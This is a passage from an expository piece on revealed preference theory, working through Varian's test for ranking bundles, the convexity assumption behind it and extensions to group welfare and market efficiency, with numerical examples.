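For example, Ana's purchase (3, 4) is strictly revealed preferred to (2, 5), so any supporting price of (2, 5) must satisfy $2q_1 + 5q_2 < 3q_1 + 4q_2$, or $q_2 < q_1$. She could have bought (2, 5) only when food cost more than fuel. This agrees with the earlier finding that buying (2, 5) at prices (1, 2) would contradict her first purchase.

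If the record satisfies GARP, every bundle x has at least one supporting price. As Chambers and Echenique note, we can take any concave utility function that fits the record and choose prices at which a person with that function would buy x.

Varian calls y *revealed worse* than x if x is strictly revealed preferred to y at every supporting price of x. Equivalently, x is *revealed better* than y. The planner doesn't know at what prices person A would have bought x, but she doesn't need to if all the possible prices lead to the same ranking.

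For person A, every price vector supports x. Neither of her purchases is revealed preferred to x, since it would have cost 10.5 each time and she spent only 8. There are three possibilities for the imaginary purchase:

- If fuel costs more than food, (6, 1) is cheaper than x. So x is strictly revealed preferred to (6, 1), which she bought when y cost only 4.
- If food costs more than fuel, (1, 6) is cheaper than x. So x is strictly revealed preferred to (1, 6), which she bought when y cost the same.
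- If the two goods cost the same, x costs exactly as much as (6, 1). So x is weakly revealed preferred to (6, 1), which is strictly revealed preferred to y.

Each chain contains at least one strict link, so y is revealed worse than x. The strict link comes from the imaginary purchase in the second case and from a real purchase in the third.

### Fact 4

Listing cases like this is impractical with nine goods and thirty purchases. Varian's Fact 4 replaces the list with a search for a supporting price of x at which x is *not* strictly revealed preferred to y. If no such counterexample exists, y is revealed worse than x.

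At such a price, x must satisfy the conditions in Fact 2, and there must be no strict chain from x to y. If x cost more than y, there would be a direct strict chain, so x must cost no more than y. A chain could also pass through a purchase $x^k$ that is revealed preferred to y. If $x^k$ is weakly revealed preferred to y, the step from x to $x^k$ must not be strict, so x must cost no more than $x^k$. If $x^k$ is strictly revealed preferred to y, even a weak step would complete a strict chain, so x must cost less than $x^k$.

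These conditions have the same form as the ones in Fact 2, and we can write them all together:

$$
\begin{aligned}
q \cdot x &\le q \cdot x^k && \text{for every } x^k \text{ weakly revealed preferred to } x \text{ or to } y,\\
q \cdot x &< q \cdot x^k && \text{for every } x^k \text{ strictly revealed preferred to } x \text{ or to } y,\\
q \cdot x &\le q \cdot y.
\end{aligned}
$$

According to Fact 4, y is revealed worse than x exactly when no nonzero $q \ge 0$ solves this system.

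The last line is easy to miss in Varian's article because it follows from his convention that every bundle is revealed preferred to itself, which puts y on the list of bundles weakly revealed preferred to y. Chambers and Echenique write the line out separately. Leaving it out would break the test. Suppose we have observed no purchases, and x = (2, 2) and y = (1, 1). Every monotone utility function ranks x higher. Without the last line there would be no inequalities, so any $q$ would be a solution and the test would fail to rank the two bundles. With it, we need $2q_1 + 2q_2 \le q_1 + q_2$, which no nonzero $q \ge 0$ satisfies.

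For person A, (6, 1) is strictly revealed preferred to y and (1, 6) is weakly revealed preferred to y. The system is

$$
\begin{aligned}
3.5q_1 + 3.5q_2 &< 6q_1 + q_2 && \Longrightarrow \quad q_2 < q_1,\\
3.5q_1 + 3.5q_2 &\le q_1 + 6q_2 && \Longrightarrow \quad q_1 \le q_2,\\
3.5q_1 + 3.5q_2 &\le 4q_1 && \Longrightarrow \quad 7q_2 \le q_1.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first two lines already contradict each other because x is exactly halfway between the two purchases. At any prices, x costs the average of the two, so it can't be both cheaper than one and no more expensive than the other. Therefore, y is revealed worse than x.

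Two different utility functions fit A's record. The first, the smaller of $z_1 + 2z_2$ and $2z_1 + z_2$, gives both purchases 8, x 10.5 and y 4. The second, the smaller of $z_1 + 2z_2 - 4$ and $2z_1 + z_2 - 8$, gives (6, 1) a score of 4, x 2.5, and both (1, 6) and y 0. The tie between (1, 6) and y is consistent with her record because they cost the same when she bought (1, 6). The strength of A's preference for x over y depends on the function, but every concave function that fits her record ranks x above y.

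### What one strict link does

Chambers and Echenique use an example in which a shopper buys (1, 2) and (0, 4), both at prices (2, 1). Both bundles cost 4, so each is weakly revealed preferred to the other. Now compare x = (0.5, 3), which is halfway between them, with y = (0, 4). This gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
0.5q_1 + 3q_2 &\le q_1 + 2q_2 && \Longrightarrow \quad 2q_2 \le q_1,\\
0.5q_1 + 3q_2 &\le 4q_2 && \Longrightarrow \quad q_1 \le 2q_2.
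\end{aligned}
$$

The last line of the system repeats the second of these, because y is one of the purchases. The prices q = (2, 1) solve the system, so y isn't revealed worse. Every concave utility function that fits makes the two bundles equally good. The shopper must be indifferent between her two purchases, so by concavity a mixture of them is at least as good as either. It can't be better, because she could have afforded it when she bought them.

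Replace (1, 2) with (1, 2.1), again at prices (2, 1). The shopper now spends 4.1 on it, when (0, 4) would have cost only 4. One link has become strict. The new halfway bundle is x = (0.5, 3.05), and the inequalities become

$$
\begin{aligned}
0.5q_1 + 3.05q_2 &< q_1 + 2.1q_2 && \Longrightarrow \quad 1.9q_2 < q_1,\\
0.5q_1 + 3.05q_2 &\le 4q_2 && \Longrightarrow \quad q_1 \le 1.9q_2.
\end{aligned}
$$

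No prices satisfy both conditions, so (0.5, 3.05) is strictly better than (0, 4) for every concave monotone utility function that fits. A change of a tenth of a unit of fuel has turned a certain tie into a certain ranking, so small errors in the data can change the test's result.

Strict rankings can also arise without strict links between purchases. With the original purchases of (1, 2) and (0, 4), the bundle (1, 3) is strictly better than (0, 4). Because (1, 2) has the same amount of food as (1, 3) and less fuel, it can cost as much as (1, 3) only if fuel is free. But (0, 4) can cost as much as (1, 3) only if fuel costs at least as much as food, so food must be free too. The only solution is q = (0, 0), which doesn't count, so the ranking is strict. The strictness comes from mixing three parts of (1, 2) with one part of (0, 4). The mixture, (0.75, 2.5), is as good as (0, 4), and (1, 3)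 has more of both goods.

### Why the test misses nothing

Fact 4 determines whether x ranks above y at every supporting price, but the planner wants to know whether x ranks above y under every utility function that fits the observed choices. Varian's Facts 5, 6 and 16 connect the two questions.

Suppose that y is revealed worse than x, and take any concave monotone utility function $u$ that fits the observed choices. The bundles that $u$ ranks above x form a convex set, so we can draw a straight budget line through x that doesn't cut into the set. Someone with this utility function would be willing to buy x at the corresponding prices, so those prices support x. By assumption, x is strictly revealed preferred to y at all supporting prices, so $u(x) > u(y)$. The argument needs convexity to draw the budget line. If the bundles better than x surrounded it on both sides, there might be no prices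 at which the person would buy it.

Now suppose that some $q$ does solve the system, so that y isn't revealed worse. We need to find a utility function that fits the record and doesn't rank x higher. Start by adding the imaginary purchase $(q, x)$. The longer record satisfies GARP, and x isn't strictly revealed preferred to y. Next, add a purchase of y at one of its own supporting prices. As Chambers and Echenique explain, it doesn't matter which one we pick, because none of them can make x strictly revealed preferred to y. Any chain that made use of the new purchase would already have reached y. Finally, Fact 16 shows that the Afriat numbers are flexible enough to give y at least as much utility as x in this situation. The formula for $u$ then produces a concave monotone utility function with

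$$u(y) \ge u(x).$$

The argument fails if the inequality in Fact 6 is reversed. A utility function with $u(x) \ge u(y)$ might rank x strictly above y, so finding one wouldn't explain why the test gives no ranking.

Ana's bundles (1, 9) and (3, 4) illustrate the construction. To show that (1, 9) isn't revealed better than (3, 4), we need prices at which (1, 9) costs no more than (3, 4). This is because (3, 4) is the only purchase revealed preferred to (3, 4), and neither purchase is revealed preferred to (1, 9). The prices (3, 1) work, because (1, 9) then costs 12 and (3, 4) costs 13. These are the prices of the imaginary purchase that gave (1, 9) a score of 9 and (3, 4) a score of 10. The bundle (3, 4) isn't revealed better than (1, 9) either, because at prices (2, 1) it costs 10 and (1, 9) costs 11.

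The two halves of the argument together show that if Fact 4 doesn't rank x above y, no other test using the same purchases will let the planner do so. Some person with concave monotone utility could have made exactly these purchases and still be at least as well off with y as with x.

### Computing the answer

The computer first has to find every revealed preference that runs through a chain. It starts from a table that marks, for each pair of purchases, whether one is directly revealed preferred to the other. It then takes each purchase $k$ in turn and, wherever $i$ is revealed preferred to $k$ and $k$ to $j$, marks $i$ as revealed preferred to $j$. After going through all the purchases once, it has marked every chain. Mathematicians call the completed table the transitive closure, and Demuynck and Hjertstrand report that Varian's procedure uses an algorithm that Stephen Warshall published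 in 1962. With $n$ purchases it takes about $n^3$ steps, or about 33,000 for 32 purchases.

A second table can list the chains that contain a strict link. If a purchase is strictly revealed preferred to itself, the record violates GARP and there is no point in continuing.

The remaining task is a linear program, a standard problem in which a computer looks for numbers that satisfy linear inequalities. The unknowns are the prices in $q$, one for each good. Each of the $n$ purchases adds at most one line because of x and one because of y, so the system has at most $2n + 1$ lines, including the last one. Many of these lines are duplicates.

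Standard programs don't accept strict inequalities, but we can replace them with weak ones. Multiplying $q$ by a positive constant doesn't change whether it solves the system, so wherever the system requires $x$ to cost less than $x^k$, we can require it to cost at least 1 less. If the system has no strict inequalities, we require the prices to add up to 1, to exclude $q = 0$.

Erwin Diewert had already used linear programming in 1973 to simplify Afriat's proof. Polisson and Renou credit Varian with explicitly linking GARP to Afriat's condition, which Afriat called cyclical consistency, and with promoting the approach as a "nonparametric" alternative to the usual way of analysing demand. The usual way is to assume a particular formula for utility or demand, estimate its coefficients from the data, and compute welfare from the result. If the formula is wrong, the welfare ranking may be wrong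 too. Varian's inequalities need no formula, but they leave some pairs of bundles unranked.

### Putting bounds on money

A ranking doesn't show how much better off someone is. One way to measure this is *money-metric utility*, the smallest amount of money that would buy a bundle as good as x at some fixed prices $q$:

$$m(q, x) = \min \{\, q \cdot z : u(z) \ge u(x) \,\}.$$

At fixed prices, a better bundle always has a higher $m$, so $m$ is itself a utility function, measured in money. It also gives a cost-of-living index. If someone bought x at the old prices, the index is the money she would need at the new prices to be just as well off, divided by what she spent.

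Computing $m$ exactly requires the true utility function, but a record of purchases gives bounds. The cost of any bundle that is revealed at least as good as x is an upper bound, because that much money is certainly enough to be as well off as with x. For a lower bound, we take the cost of the cheapest bundle that isn't revealed worse than x. If someone had any less money than this, everything she could afford would be worse than x.

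Suppose Ana bought (4, 2) at prices (1, 2), and that prices then change to (3, 1). We can bound how much money she needs at the new prices to be as well off as she was with (4, 2). She needs at most 14 units, since that is what (4, 2) now costs. Her other purchase, (3, 4), lowers the upper bound to 13, because it is revealed at least as good as (4, 2) and costs 13. For the lower bound, any bundle that costs less than 4 at the new prices would have cost less than 8 at the old ones. Ana spent 8 on (4, 2), so any such bundle is worse than (4, 2). The bundle (0, 4) costs exactly 4 and isn't revealed worse, so the lower bound is 4. Ana therefore needs between 4 and 13 units, a slightly narrower range than the 4 to 14 we would get without her other purchase. Under the utility function "the smaller of $2z_1 + z_2$ and $z_1 + 2z_2$", the true figure is 8.

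### American consumption, 1947 to 1978

Varian applied these methods to total consumption in the United States from 1947 to 1978, divided into nine categories of goods. He treated the country as a single shopper who made one purchase a year. The 32 purchases satisfied GARP, so one concave utility function could explain all of them.

His bounds on the cost of living were less impressive. They were tighter than the classical bounds in only two years. The classical bounds use only the data for the two years being compared.

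The reason is that American budgets grew steadily. Another year's purchase can lower the upper bound for a given year only if it is revealed at least as good as that year's bundle and also costs less at the new prices. In Ana's case, (3, 4) met both conditions because her real income was about the same on both days and relative prices changed a lot. But Americans consumed more in nearly every year of the period, and relative prices changed slowly in comparison. The bundles revealed better than the 1955 bundle, for example, were mostly from later, richer years. They contained more of most goods, so they cost more at almost any plausible prices, and knowing that people preferred them doesn't reveal a cheaper way to reach the 1955 standard of living.

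Steady growth also makes it hard for a country to fail GARP. If each year's total was unaffordable in every earlier year, a total can be revealed preferred only to earlier totals, so no cycle is possible. The American totals would probably have passed the test even if many Americans had been choosing inconsistently.

A country's total purchases can satisfy GARP even when one resident's purchases violate it. If Ana buys (3, 4) at prices (2, 1) in the first year and (2, 5) at prices (1, 2) in the second, she violates GARP, so no monotone utility function can explain her purchases. If the country's only other resident buys (1, 1) in the first year and (6, 1) in the second, the national totals are (4, 5) and (8, 6). At the first year's prices, the second total costs 22, and the country spent only 13. At the second year's prices, the first total costs 14, and the country spent 20. The second total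 is therefore strictly revealed preferred to the first, and the first isn't revealed preferred to the second, so the country satisfies GARP.

Even if everyone chooses consistently, the total may rank higher while some people are worse off, as with the older comparisons of national income.

In a 2022 version of their article, Chambers and Echenique show that an economist can construct a representative consumer under very general conditions if free to choose the distribution of income as part of the explanation. They see this as a warning about how weak a theory becomes without limits on that distribution. Varian would have needed separate records for each American to find out whether all of them were better off in 1978 than in 1947.

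## Why the ranking depends on convex preferences, 1992 to 2026

Varian's test gives a yes-or-no answer. It showed that y = (4, 0) is worse than x = (3.5, 3.5) for person A, who bought (6, 1) and (1, 6), because no prices satisfy a certain set of inequalities. An equivalent argument needs no hypothetical prices. Person A could have afforded (4, 0) both times, and the first time she would have had money left over. So (1, 6) is at least as good as (4, 0), and (6, 1) is better. The bundle x is halfway between (6, 1) and (1, 6), so if her preferences are convex, x should be better than (4, 0) too.

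### Averages of better bundles

Chambers and Echenique turn this argument into a definition. A bundle x *bests* y if x is a weighted average of bundles that are each revealed preferred to y. It *strictly bests* y if at least one bundle with a positive weight is strictly revealed preferred to y. Besides suitable purchases, the average can include y itself and any bundle with at least as much of every good as a suitable purchase.

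Their Theorem 1 is that $u(x) > u(y)$ for every concave monotone utility function that rationalises the record if and only if x strictly bests y. The "if" part has a short proof. Write x as the average $\sum_l w_l z^l$, where the weights $w_l$ are positive and add up to 1. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
u(x) &\ge \sum_l w_l\, u(z^l)\\
&> \sum_l w_l\, u(y) = u(y).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is the definition of concavity. The second holds because every $z^l$ is at least as good as $y$ and at least one is better.

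The proof uses slightly more than convex preferences. If one bundle is better than y and another is as good as y, convexity guarantees only that a mixture of the two is at least as good as y, but the proof requires the mixture to be better. Chambers and Echenique call the extra property explicit quasiconcavity, which means that whenever two bundles aren't equally good, any mixture containing some of each is better than the worse one. This property is weaker than concavity, and it is enough for the "if" part. The "only if" part carries over because every concave function has the property.

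Varian already had most of the answer in 1982. Take y and all the purchases revealed preferred to y, form every weighted average of them, and add every bundle that has at least as much of each good as one of these averages. The result is a region called the convex monotone hull. Varian showed that every bundle in its interior is revealed better than y. In 1992 Vicki Knoblauch proved that no bundle outside the hull is. Heufer and Hjertstrand (2017), in *Homothetic Preferences Revealed*, combine the two results:

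$$\text{interior of the hull} \;\subseteq\; \text{bundles revealed better than } y \;\subseteq\; \text{hull}.$$

The remaining case is a bundle on the edge of the hull, where the ranking depends on strict links. In the earlier example, the halfway bundles (0.5, 3) and (0.5, 3.05) are both on the edge of their hulls, but only the second is certain to be better than (0, 4). Theorem 1 also covers such cases.

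Knoblauch studied the upper bound on money-metric utility, which for Ana's bundle (4, 2) at prices (3, 1) was 13, the cost of (3, 4). Varian had defined the bound using all of the infinitely many bundles revealed better than the original one, including mixtures of purchases. But a mixture can't cost less than the cheapest purchase in it, because its cost is an average of theirs. Mixtures of (3, 4) and (4, 2), for example, cost between 13 and 14. So it is enough to look at the purchases, and Knoblauch showed that the resulting bound is the best possible with the observed data.

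This bound doesn't depend on convexity. If (3, 4) is at least as good as (4, 2), then 13 units of money are enough, however Ana ranks mixtures of bundles. Rankings of bundles that nobody bought depend more on convexity.

### Where the weights come from

The "only if" part of Theorem 1 starts from Varian's inequalities. For person A they are

$$
\begin{aligned}
2.5q_1 - 2.5q_2 &> 0 && \text{from } (6,1),\\
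-2.5q_1 + 2.5q_2 &\ge 0 && \text{from } (1,6),\\
0.5q_1 - 3.5q_2 &\ge 0 && \text{from } y = (4,0).
\end{aligned}
$$

The coefficients in each line are the quantities in the named bundle minus those in x. If we add half of the first line to half of the second, everything on the left cancels and we get 0 > 0. The multipliers, ½ and ½, are the weights that make x an average of (6, 1) and (1, 6).

Adding the last two lines gives a second contradiction, since $-2q_1 - q_2 \ge 0$ is impossible unless both prices are zero. The multipliers put equal weight on (1, 6) and (4, 0), and the average of those bundles is (2.5, 3). Since (1, 6) is at least as good as (4, 0), so is (2.5, 3), and x has more of both goods. The planner could therefore have ranked x above y without seeing person A buy (6, 1).

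Linear programming duality guarantees that this works. If a system of linear inequalities has no solution, we can multiply the inequalities by non-negative numbers and add them up to get an impossible statement. Each inequality here compares the cost of x with the cost of some other bundle. If we scale the multipliers to add up to 1, the weighted average of those other bundles has no more of any good than x. We can then add whatever is missing to the bundles so that their average is exactly x. For the sum to be impossible, either a strict inequality must have a positive multiplier or the original average must have less of every good than x, and in both cases at least one link to y is strict.

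This leaves one gap. Varian's system also has lines for purchases that are revealed preferred to x, and these might receive positive weights without being revealed preferred to y. Chambers and Echenique show that this can't happen if the record satisfies GARP. Suppose that $w$ is such a purchase and that x was affordable when the person bought it. None of the bundles in the average that are revealed preferred to y can have been affordable then, or $w$ would be revealed preferred to y through them. They all cost more than $w$, but the average costs no more than $w$, so some other bundle in the average must have cost strictly less. That bundle isn't revealed preferred to y either, and $w$ is strictly revealed preferred to it. We can now repeat the argument with that bundle in place of $w$. Since the list is finite, we eventually return to a bundle we have already used, and this completes a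 cycle that GARP forbids. (If $w$ is linked to x through other purchases, the same argument applies to the last purchase in the chain.)

A planner can support a yes from Varian's test by publishing a list of weights, and a no by publishing a price vector. Anyone with the purchase records can check either one with a calculator.

### The same purchases without convexity

Now suppose person A's utility from $a$ units of food and $b$ units of fuel is

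$$u(a, b) = \max\{\min(a,\, 5+b),\ \min(b,\, 5+a)\}.$$

Someone with this utility function concentrates on one of the goods and only needs the other once she has more than 5 units of the first. With 8 to spend at prices (1, 2), she concentrates on food and buys (6, 1), which gives her a utility of 6. Concentrating on fuel would give her at most 4, because fuel costs 2 a unit. Similarly, at prices (2, 1) she concentrates on fuel and buys (1, 6). Person A made exactly these purchases.

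But this utility function gives (4, 0) a value of 4 and (3.5, 3.5) a value of 3.5. Moving her from x to y therefore makes her better off, even though the same move makes her worse off under every concave function that fits.

Varian's argument fails because his test assumes that this person would buy x at some prices, and she would not buy it at any. Whatever the prices, the cost of x is the average of the costs of (6, 1) and (1, 6), so at least one of these bundles costs no more than x, and either would give her a utility of 6.

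Assuming convexity can change what we learn about welfare from a record of purchases, even though, by Afriat's theorem, purchases from ordinary linear budgets can never refute convexity. A record is consistent if *at least one* utility function fits it, and whenever one fits, a concave one does too. But a ranking has to hold for *every* function that fits. Assuming convexity removes many of these functions, including the one above, and the ranking may fail only for functions that were removed. The planner can't tell from the purchases whether she was right to remove them.

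The ranking holds under a much weaker assumption than convexity everywhere. Suppose that x strictly bests y and that the person would buy x at some prices. At those prices, the cost of x is the average of the costs of the bundles that make it up. Either one of these bundles costs strictly less than x, or they all cost the same as x and one of them is strictly revealed preferred to y. Both cases give a strict chain from x to y without using convexity. Convexity therefore matters only for bundles that the person would never choose from a linear budget.

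### What a missing word does

Varian's Fact 5 applies his ranking to "any utility function that rationalizes the data". Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2016), in *Non-Parametric Bounds for Non-Convex Preferences*, point out that it should have been restricted to convex preferences. They give two counterexamples and note that nobody had discussed this restriction, although the method had become textbook material.

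In the first, a shopper's utility is $a^3b$ if she has at least as much of the first good as of the second, and $ab^3$ otherwise. She has 80 to spend, once at prices (1, 1.13) and once at prices (1.13, 1). Each time she buys 60 units of the cheaper good and about 17.7 of the other. The concave function $a^{0.9} + b^{0.9}$ explains both purchases perfectly. She could have afforded (25, 48) both times, and (40, 40) has more of both goods than the average of her purchases, so every convex monotone preference that fits her purchases ranks (40, 40) above (25, 48). But she prefers (25, 48), since her utility is 2,764,800 there and 2,560,000 at (40, 40).

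The second example is about investment. There are two equally likely states of the world, and a portfolio (3, 1) pays 3 in the first state and 1 in the second. The investor's utility is the square root of the larger payment plus a quarter of the square root of the smaller one. She is "elation seeking", which means she gives extra weight to the better outcome. With a wealth of 1, at prices (0.25, 0.40), she buys the portfolio (3.85, 0.094). The risky portfolio (0.39, 1.806) would have cost only 0.82. Mixing 71% of that portfolio with 29% of the one she bought gives about (1.39, 1.31). The safe portfolio (1.39, 1.39) pays at least as much as this mix in both states and more in one.

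Under convex monotone preferences, the safe portfolio is therefore better than the risky one. But the investor gets a utility of 1.47 from the safe portfolio and 1.50 from the risky one. A financial adviser who relied on Varian's ranking would predict her choice wrongly and might persuade her to choose the safe portfolio, which is worse for her.

Halevy and colleagues propose keeping only the rankings that follow from monotonicity. Without convexity, x is certain to be better than y if it has more of every good. It is also certain to be better if it has at least as much of every good as some purchase that is revealed preferred to y, and at least one step from x to y is strict. In terms of besting, all the weight has to be on a single bundle. They cite a 2012 result by Jan Heufer which implies that no larger set of rankings holds for all monotone preferences.

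As a result, the planner loses many rankings. Person A's purchases still rank (6, 2) above (4, 0), because (6, 2) contains (6, 1), but they no longer rank (3.5, 3.5) above (4, 0). For the investor, a safe portfolio ranks above the risky one only if it pays at least as much in both states.

### Evidence that can refute convexity

Halevy and colleagues conclude that economists should use other kinds of choices, such as choices between just two bundles, to look for non-convex preferences. If person A picks (4, 0) when the only alternative is (3.5, 3.5), and isn't making a mistake, that single choice shows that her preferences aren't both convex and monotone.

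Quah and Tang provide a test for any such collection of evidence, which consists of pairs in which the first bundle is known to be at least as good as the second and pairs in which it is known to be strictly better. The test starts with any finite set of bundles. It adds every mixture of bundles in the set and every bundle known to be at least as good as one in the set, and repeats this for as long as possible. If someone has convex preferences, a mixture of bundles is at least as good as the worst of them, so everything in the enlarged set is at least as good as the worst of the original bundles. That worst bundle cannot be strictly better than anything in the enlarged set, so the evidence fails the test if every original bundle is known to be strictly better than some bundle in the enlarged set.

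Quah and Tang call this the separating property. Their main theorem is that some convex preference fits the evidence if and only if every finite set of bundles has the property.

The earlier shopper who faced a surcharge is an example. Her three purchases were (5.5, 0), (0, 5.5) and (1, 4), and the first two are both strictly better than (1, 4). The enlarged set also contains the mixture of the first two, (2.75, 2.75). This mixture is strictly worse than (1, 4), because she chose (1, 4) when she could have had (3, 3), which has more of both goods than the mixture. None of the three purchases can be the worst, so no convex monotone preference fits her choices.

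For 30 purchases, Quah and Tang's algorithm needs at most 30 rounds, whereas checking every possible set would mean checking about a billion. The algorithm starts with all the purchases and crosses out those that could be the worst, meaning those not known to be strictly better than anything in the enlarged set. It repeats this with the remaining purchases until it can cross out no more. A convex preference fits if and only if every purchase has been crossed out. With the shopper's actual purchases, the algorithm crosses out none in the first round. Had she bought (3, 3) on the third day, it would have crossed out (5.5, 0) and (0, 5.5) in the first round and (3, 3) in the second.

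The same test extends Varian's ranking to other kinds of evidence. If no convex preference fits both the evidence and the claim that y is at least as good as x, then x must be better than y.

Convexity is testable only when a mixture of two unaffordable bundles can be affordable. With the surcharge, (5.5, 0) and (0, 5.5) were both too expensive, but (2.75, 2.75), halfway between them, was affordable, so the shopper could turn down a mixture of two bundles she liked. This can't happen with linear budgets, where any mixture of two unaffordable bundles is also unaffordable. It can't happen with bulk discounts either. Suppose she could afford any bundle satisfying *either* $z_1 + 2z_2 \le 9$ *or* $2z_1 + z_2 \le 9$, so that buying a lot of one good makes it cheaper. The unaffordable bundles then form a convex set, and Quah and Tang show that GARP is again enough to guarantee that some convex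 preference fits her choices, even with infinitely many purchases.

With budgets like the surcharge, a convex preference may fit the shopper's choices even though no continuous convex preference does. A theorem that Laurens Cherchye, Thomas Demuynck and Bram De Rock published in 2014 implied otherwise, but Quah and Tang give a counterexample with two purchases, (0, 3) and (6, 0), where (6, 0) is strictly better. If preferences were continuous, bundles close enough to (6, 0) would also be better than (0, 3). Convexity would then make some bundles at least as good as (0, 3) even though they were strictly affordable when the shopper chose (0, 3).

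Quah and Tang also applied their test to data from an experiment by Carlos Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, in which 103 people each faced 37 pairs of lotteries and could choose either lottery or one of three mixtures of the two. The choices of 100 people fitted a preference for higher payoffs, and all 100 also fitted a convex one. Convexity made a difference only when Quah and Tang required the preferences to be risk-averse as well. Few people passed that test exactly, so to allow for mistakes, Quah and Tang also counted how many would pass if a few of each person's choices were ignored.

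| Choices ignored, at most | Fit a risk-averse preference | Fit a convex risk-averse preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 19 |
| 1 | 46 | 34 |
| 2 | 72 | 57 |
| 3 | 82 | 74 |
| 4 | 92 | 80 |

When two choices may be ignored, 15 people behave like risk-averse people whose preferences aren't convex. This is some evidence against assuming that everyone's preferences are convex. It is only indirect evidence about shopping, because mixing two lotteries leaves it to chance which one a person gets, whereas mixing two bundles gives her some of each.

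### Should a planner assume it?

One reason to assume convexity is that people usually care less about getting more of something when they already have plenty. Someone with a full larder and a cold house will give up a lot of food for a little fuel, and someone with a warm house and an empty larder will do the reverse. This is very plausible for broad categories such as food, fuel and clothing.

Convexity is also more plausible when a bundle covers a longer period, because people have more chance to alternate between extremes. The traveller who dislikes three nights in Rome and three in Paris may be happy with six nights in each over two trips, since he can spend one trip in Rome and the other in Paris. Similarly, if person A can store her goods, getting (3.5, 3.5) every week lets her consume (6, 1) in one week and (1, 6) in the next.

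A planner can also rely on how people would get their bundles. If a reform changes incomes or prices and lets people shop for themselves with linear budgets, each person's bundle x is one she would buy at some prices. The ranking then holds whether or not her preferences are convex.

The assumption is most doubtful when a planner hands out the goods directly. A ration, a housing allocation or a standard package of services may well be something the recipient would never have chosen at any prices. Convexity also fails when goods interfere with each other or are useful only in large amounts. Half of the equipment for each of two hobbies may be less useful than all of the equipment for either. Halevy and colleagues regard non-convex preferences as common in choices that involve risk, ambiguity (risk with unknown probabilities) or other people's payoffs. Quah and Tang mention that economists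 also like convexity because it helps to prove that markets and games have equilibria, but that is not evidence that people's preferences are convex.

A sensible planner would separate the rankings that put all the weight on one bundle from those that need a mixture, and look for evidence about mixtures before relying on the latter. That evidence matters even more when the claim is that an allocation is worse for *everyone*. If 99 people have convex preferences and one has preferences like the function above, the claim can be false even though all 100 purchase records seem to support it.

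## From separate individuals to a whole group, 1996 to 2025

Varian's test compares two bundles for one person. To compare two allocations, a planner can run it once for each member of a group. If $y_i$ is revealed worse than $x_i$ for every person $i$, then $u_i(x_i) > u_i(y_i)$ for every $i$, whichever of the concave monotone utility functions that fit the records are the true ones. So any social welfare function $W$ that rises with each person's utility satisfies

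$$W\big(u_1(x_1), \dots, u_n(x_n)\big) > W\big(u_1(y_1), \dots, u_n(y_n)\big).$$

The sum of utilities is one such function, and so is any weighted sum with positive weights. The utility of the worst-off person works too, because it rises when everyone's utility does. But functions that penalise inequality heavily may not work. For example, average utility minus the gap between the highest and lowest utilities falls from 1 to 0.5 when two people's utilities rise from 1 each to 2 and 5.

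This result fails if even one comparison is unsettled. Suppose the group is person A, with (3.5, 3.5) in x and (4, 0) in y, and Ana, with (3, 4) in x and (1, 9) in y. A is certainly better off with x, but we can't tell from Ana's purchases which of her bundles is better for her. A utility function equal to the smaller of $2z_1 + z_2$ and $z_1 + 2z_2$ fits both women's purchases. With this function, A's utility is 6.5 higher in x than in y, and Ana's is 1 lower. A weighted sum therefore ranks y above x if Ana's weight is more than 6.5 times A's. Requiring equal weights doesn't help, because A's utility function still fits her purchases after we divide it by 10, which reduces her gain from x to 0.65, less than Ana's loss of 1.

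If person $j$'s comparison of $x_j$ and $y_j$ is unsettled, some utility function that fits $j$'s choices has $u_j(y_j) \ge u_j(x_j)$. A welfare function that puts all the weight on $j$ then doesn't rank x strictly above y. If $u_j(y_j)$ is strictly higher, this also holds when the other people have positive weights, as long as $j$'s weight is large enough.

Theorem 1 of Chambers and Echenique says that x is certain to be better than y exactly when x strictly bests y, so it settles strict comparisons but not exact ties. If a reform leaves one person's bundle unchanged, no test will show that she is worse off without the reform. A planner who demanded a strict ranking for everybody would then have to reject the claim that the reform is an improvement, even if it helped a million other people. The same problem arises with the shopper who bought (1, 2) and (0, 4) at the same prices and is certain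 to be indifferent between (0.5, 3) and (0, 4).

Weak besting, which requires no strict link, solves this problem because a bundle that bests another is at least as good under every concave utility function that fits the observed choices. If $x_i$ bests $y_i$ for everyone, and strictly bests it for at least one person, then x Pareto dominates y whatever the true utilities are. Any weighted sum of utilities with positive weights then ranks x above y.

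### Earlier tests of markets and efficiency

So far the planner has had a particular alternative in mind. To find out whether y is *efficient*, she has to compare it with every other way of dividing the same goods, and there are infinitely many if the goods are divisible.

Economists first applied Afriat's inequalities to whole markets to test a theory of prices rather than to assess welfare. Brown and Matzkin (1996), in *Testable Restrictions on the Equilibrium Manifold*, asked whether market data could ever contradict the theory that prices balance the demands of utility-maximising consumers. Earlier theorems had suggested that this theory places almost no restrictions on prices. Brown and Matzkin assumed that an economist observes prices, each person's income and the total quantity of each good on several occasions, but not who consumed what.

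Such data can contradict the theory. Suppose two people share a total of (3, 4) at prices (2, 1), and later a total of (2, 5) at prices (1, 2). The first total is worth 10 and the second 12. One person spends 9.5 the first time and 11.5 the second. Her second purchase was part of (2, 5), so it would have cost at most 9 at the first prices. Her first purchase was part of (3, 4), so it would have cost at most 11 at the second prices. Each time, she could have made her other purchase for less than she spent, and no monotone utility function can explain this.

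Most cases are harder. An Afriat inequality multiplies the marginal utility of income, $\lambda$, by the difference in cost between two bundles. When both $\lambda$ and the bundles are unknown, the inequality contains products of unknowns, and linear programming no longer works. Brown and Matzkin used the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem, which guarantees that an algorithm can remove the unknowns from any finite system of polynomial inequalities. For example, the quadratic equation $ax^2 + bx + c = 0$ with $a \ne 0$ has a real solution for $x$ exactly when $b^2 - 4ac \ge 0$, a condition that doesn't contain $x$.

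The algorithm can be too slow to use because its running time is doubly exponential in the worst case. But proving that the theory is testable doesn't require running it. Brown (1997) explains in *Three Lectures on the Walrasian Hypotheses for Exchange Economies* that it is enough to find one set of market data that fits the theory and one that doesn't. According to the 2022 version of Chambers and Echenique's article, Brown and Matzkin gave an explicit condition on the data only for two people and two observations.

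Bachmann (2006), in *Testable Implications of Pareto Efficiency and Individual Rationality*, studied what efficiency implies when an economist sees what people started with and what they ended up with, but no prices. He found that the only restriction efficiency imposes is that nothing goes to waste. Chambers and Echenique explain why. If everyone's utility is the total quantity of food and fuel they have, any division of the goods is efficient, because one person can gain only if another loses. The argument still holds when these utilities are changed slightly to make them strictly concave.

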